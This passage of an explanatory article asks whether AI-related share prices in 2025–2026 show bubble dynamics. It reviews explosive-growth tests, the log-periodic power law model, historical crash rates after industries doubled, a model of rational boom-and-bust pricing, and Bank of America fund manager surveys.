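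*Speculative Bubbles in the Recent AI Boom* (Basele, Phillips and Shi, 2025) applied this approach to the Nasdaq and the Magnificent Seven from January 2017 to January 2025. It accounted for movements in the wider market and in each company's industry. It found explosive periods in the index and in all seven companies' shares. From December 2022, the month after ChatGPT's release, it found such periods in the index and in every company's shares except Apple's.

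That is good evidence that prices accelerated, but not that they were too high. Explosive growth in profits can produce the same pattern. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold in a year, and a share price that rose only as fast would look explosive. Using the price-to-sales ratio helps, but investors may sensibly pay more per dollar of sales when they expect faster growth. Nvidia was among the companies with explosive periods before 2022, and its shares later rose several times over, so an investor who sold at the first warning would have missed most of the gain. The data end a year before the 2026 spending plans, so they can't show how investors priced those plans.

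### Models of faster-than-exponential growth

The log-periodic power law, or LPPL, goes further and estimates when a boom is most likely to end. The physicist Didier Sornette and his colleagues developed the usual form:

log p(t) = A + B(T − t)ᵐ + C(T − t)ᵐ cos[ω log(T − t) − φ]

Here p is the price, t is the date and T is the critical time, when the acceleration can't continue. The B term describes the acceleration. If B is −0.5, m is 0.5, time is measured in years and the C term is left out, the price would rise by 14%, 17%, 23% and 65% in the last four years before T. With ordinary exponential growth, it would rise by the same percentage every year. The explanation for the acceleration is that rising prices attract buyers, whose purchases raise prices further.

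The C term adds swings that get shorter as T approaches. If ω is about 9, each swing lasts half as long as the one before. These swings are meant to reflect a struggle between buyers who follow the trend and sellers who doubt it.

T is the date when a crash is most likely, but a boom can end earlier or fade slowly instead. The formula has seven adjustable numbers, so it can fit many price paths that were never bubbles. A small change in the starting date can also move T a lot. Cao and colleagues tried to improve the method in 2025 by adding measures of hype and sentiment from text. Wang and Chen warn that such models can fit past bubbles too closely and then fail on a new one. News about AI is hard to classify, because heavy coverage can reflect real progress as well as hype.

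### "Localized bubble dynamics"

Wang and Chen want to combine all these methods with measures of share sales, investor sentiment and whether capex can pay for itself. They would apply them separately to chips, cloud computing, data centers, AI models and software, and sort each into one of four categories, from a well-supported "buildout" to a "fragile bubble". Assessing each part separately makes sense, because one part of the industry can be overpriced when another isn't. For example, if a hyperscaler overpays for chips, the extra money it spends adds to the chipmaker's profit.

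They conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They see the greatest risk in privately held AI labs with high valuations, software companies with thin profits and speculative data center projects. They consider leading chipmakers better supported because those companies already earn large profits.

But the paper is a review and a research plan, and it runs none of the tests on AI shares. It first presents the claim that bubbles are concentrated in those areas as a hypothesis for a future study, then repeats it nearly unchanged as the conclusion. The claim may well be right, but it is based on the judgment of two informed readers rather than on measurement.

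Share prices in 2026 only partly fit the pattern of a bubble. The Magnificent Seven index was down 3.7% for the year by late July, whereas prices rise in a growing bubble. The Philadelphia semiconductor index, which tracks 30 chip companies, gained 101% in the first half of the year, then lost 17% in July. The most bubble-like rise was therefore among the companies that Wang and Chen thought had the strongest support. The labs became easier to judge in November, when Anthropic began trading publicly. Its shares fell 9.1% on November 20, their second day, and briefly dropped below the offering price the next week. This is some evidence that buyers had paid slightly too much, though the whole market was falling at the time.

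### What happened after other industries doubled

Past booms offer a rough guide to the risk of a crash. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2019) examined US industries between 1926 and 2014 and found 40 cases in which an industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of them, or 53%, prices then fell by 40% or more within the next two years. The crash rate was about 20% after a gain of 50% and about 80% after a gain of 150%.

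The average return afterwards was not unusually low, because the industries that didn't crash often kept rising. If half the industries fall by 40% and the other half rise by 60%, the average return is 10%. An investor who sells after every doubling avoids the crashes but misses the gains. Lenders get no share of the gains, so the higher chance of a crash matters much more to a bank that has lent against AI shares or data centers than to a shareholder.

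Forty cases is a small sample. Even if they had been independent, the true crash rate could be anywhere from about 37% to 68%. They weren't, because several industries often boomed together.

The semiconductor index probably met the 100% test by the middle of 2026, or nearly did. Greenwood and his colleagues also found that crashes were more likely when prices were volatile and companies were issuing many new shares. Both were true in 2026. The index had moved 5% or more on 17 days by late July, matching its highest yearly count since 2008, and Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic all sold new shares. On this evidence, the chance of a large fall in chip shares was around one in two, far above normal. The hyperscalers did not meet the test, since their shares had barely risen that year.

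### How sensible investors can produce a bubble pattern

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) explains how share prices can rise and crash even when investors make no mistakes, so a rise and crash doesn't prove that investors were foolish.

When a technology is new, only a few small companies use it, and nobody knows how productive it will be. Investors can spread that risk by owning many other assets, so they don't demand a high return. Good news then pushes up those companies' shares. But if the technology does well enough to spread through the economy, investors can no longer avoid its risk by diversifying, so they demand a higher return and share prices fall.

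Suppose a company is expected to pay its owners $10 million next year and 4% more each year after that. If investors require an 8% annual return, the company is worth $10 million ÷ (8% − 4%), or $250 million.

| | Expected payment next year ($ million) | Required return | Value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technology is new | 10 | 8% | 250 |
| Good news arrives | 15 | 8% | 375 |
| The whole economy adopts it | 15 | 12% | 188 |

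The value falls by half in the last step, although the company's prospects are as good as ever. On a chart, the drop would look exactly like a burst bubble. The pattern is also visible only in hindsight, because people forget the technologies that didn't spread.

This account fits some of what happened in 2026. AI had become so important to the economy and the stock market that investors could hardly avoid its risk, which is a reason to demand a higher return. The account fits December 4 less well, because investors were responding to news of lower revenue. It also doesn't justify the capex. If the required return rises from 8% to 12%, a data center that earns 10% goes from a good investment to a bad one, even if building it was a sound decision at the time.

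### What fund managers think

Bank of America surveys fund managers every month. The November 2026 survey ran from November 6 to 12 and had 169 participants, who managed $461 billion, according to Eastmoney's *美银全球基金经理调查：科技股净超配比例现2006年以来最大降幅* (2026). October's survey had 161 participants, 金融界 reported.

| | October 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Net share holding more technology shares than their benchmark | 37% | 12% |
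| Named an AI bubble as the biggest tail risk | 23% | 34% |

A tail risk is an unlikely event that would do great damage. The net share in the first row is the percentage of managers who hold more technology shares than the index they are judged against, minus the percentage who hold less. Its drop from 37% to 12% was the largest since June 2006, but these figures don't measure how much of the managers' money is in technology.

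HedgeCo Insights' *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reports that only 16% of the fund managers surveyed wanted companies to increase capital spending, the lowest share since May 2020. 38% said a credit crisis was most likely to begin in hyperscalers' bonds, while 30% chose private credit. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported that 38% thought companies were spending too much on AI.

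The bubble figure counts managers who chose a bubble as their main tail risk, not those who believe there is one, according to EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Rank AI Bubble as Top Market Tail Risk* (2026). Each manager picks a single risk, so the share can rise because another worry has faded. Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026) reports that the most popular answer in October was a disorderly rise in bond yields, and that its share dropped to 13% in November. The bubble share's increase from 23% to 34% is also only slightly larger than chance could produce in samples this small.

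Fund managers may have been reacting to the market, since the November survey began the day after the Nasdaq fell 5.5%. Their opinions also don't always match their investments. In October, 45% expected an AI bubble in 2027 and 42% did not, yet the net share with extra technology holdings was the highest since August 2020. Managers can expect a bubble and still want to own the shares while they rise, much as Jensen suggested in 2024.

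In November, 52% of respondents expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a capex cut within six months, by mid-May 2027. That was a bold forecast, because two weeks earlier Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft had told investors to expect more spending in 2027.
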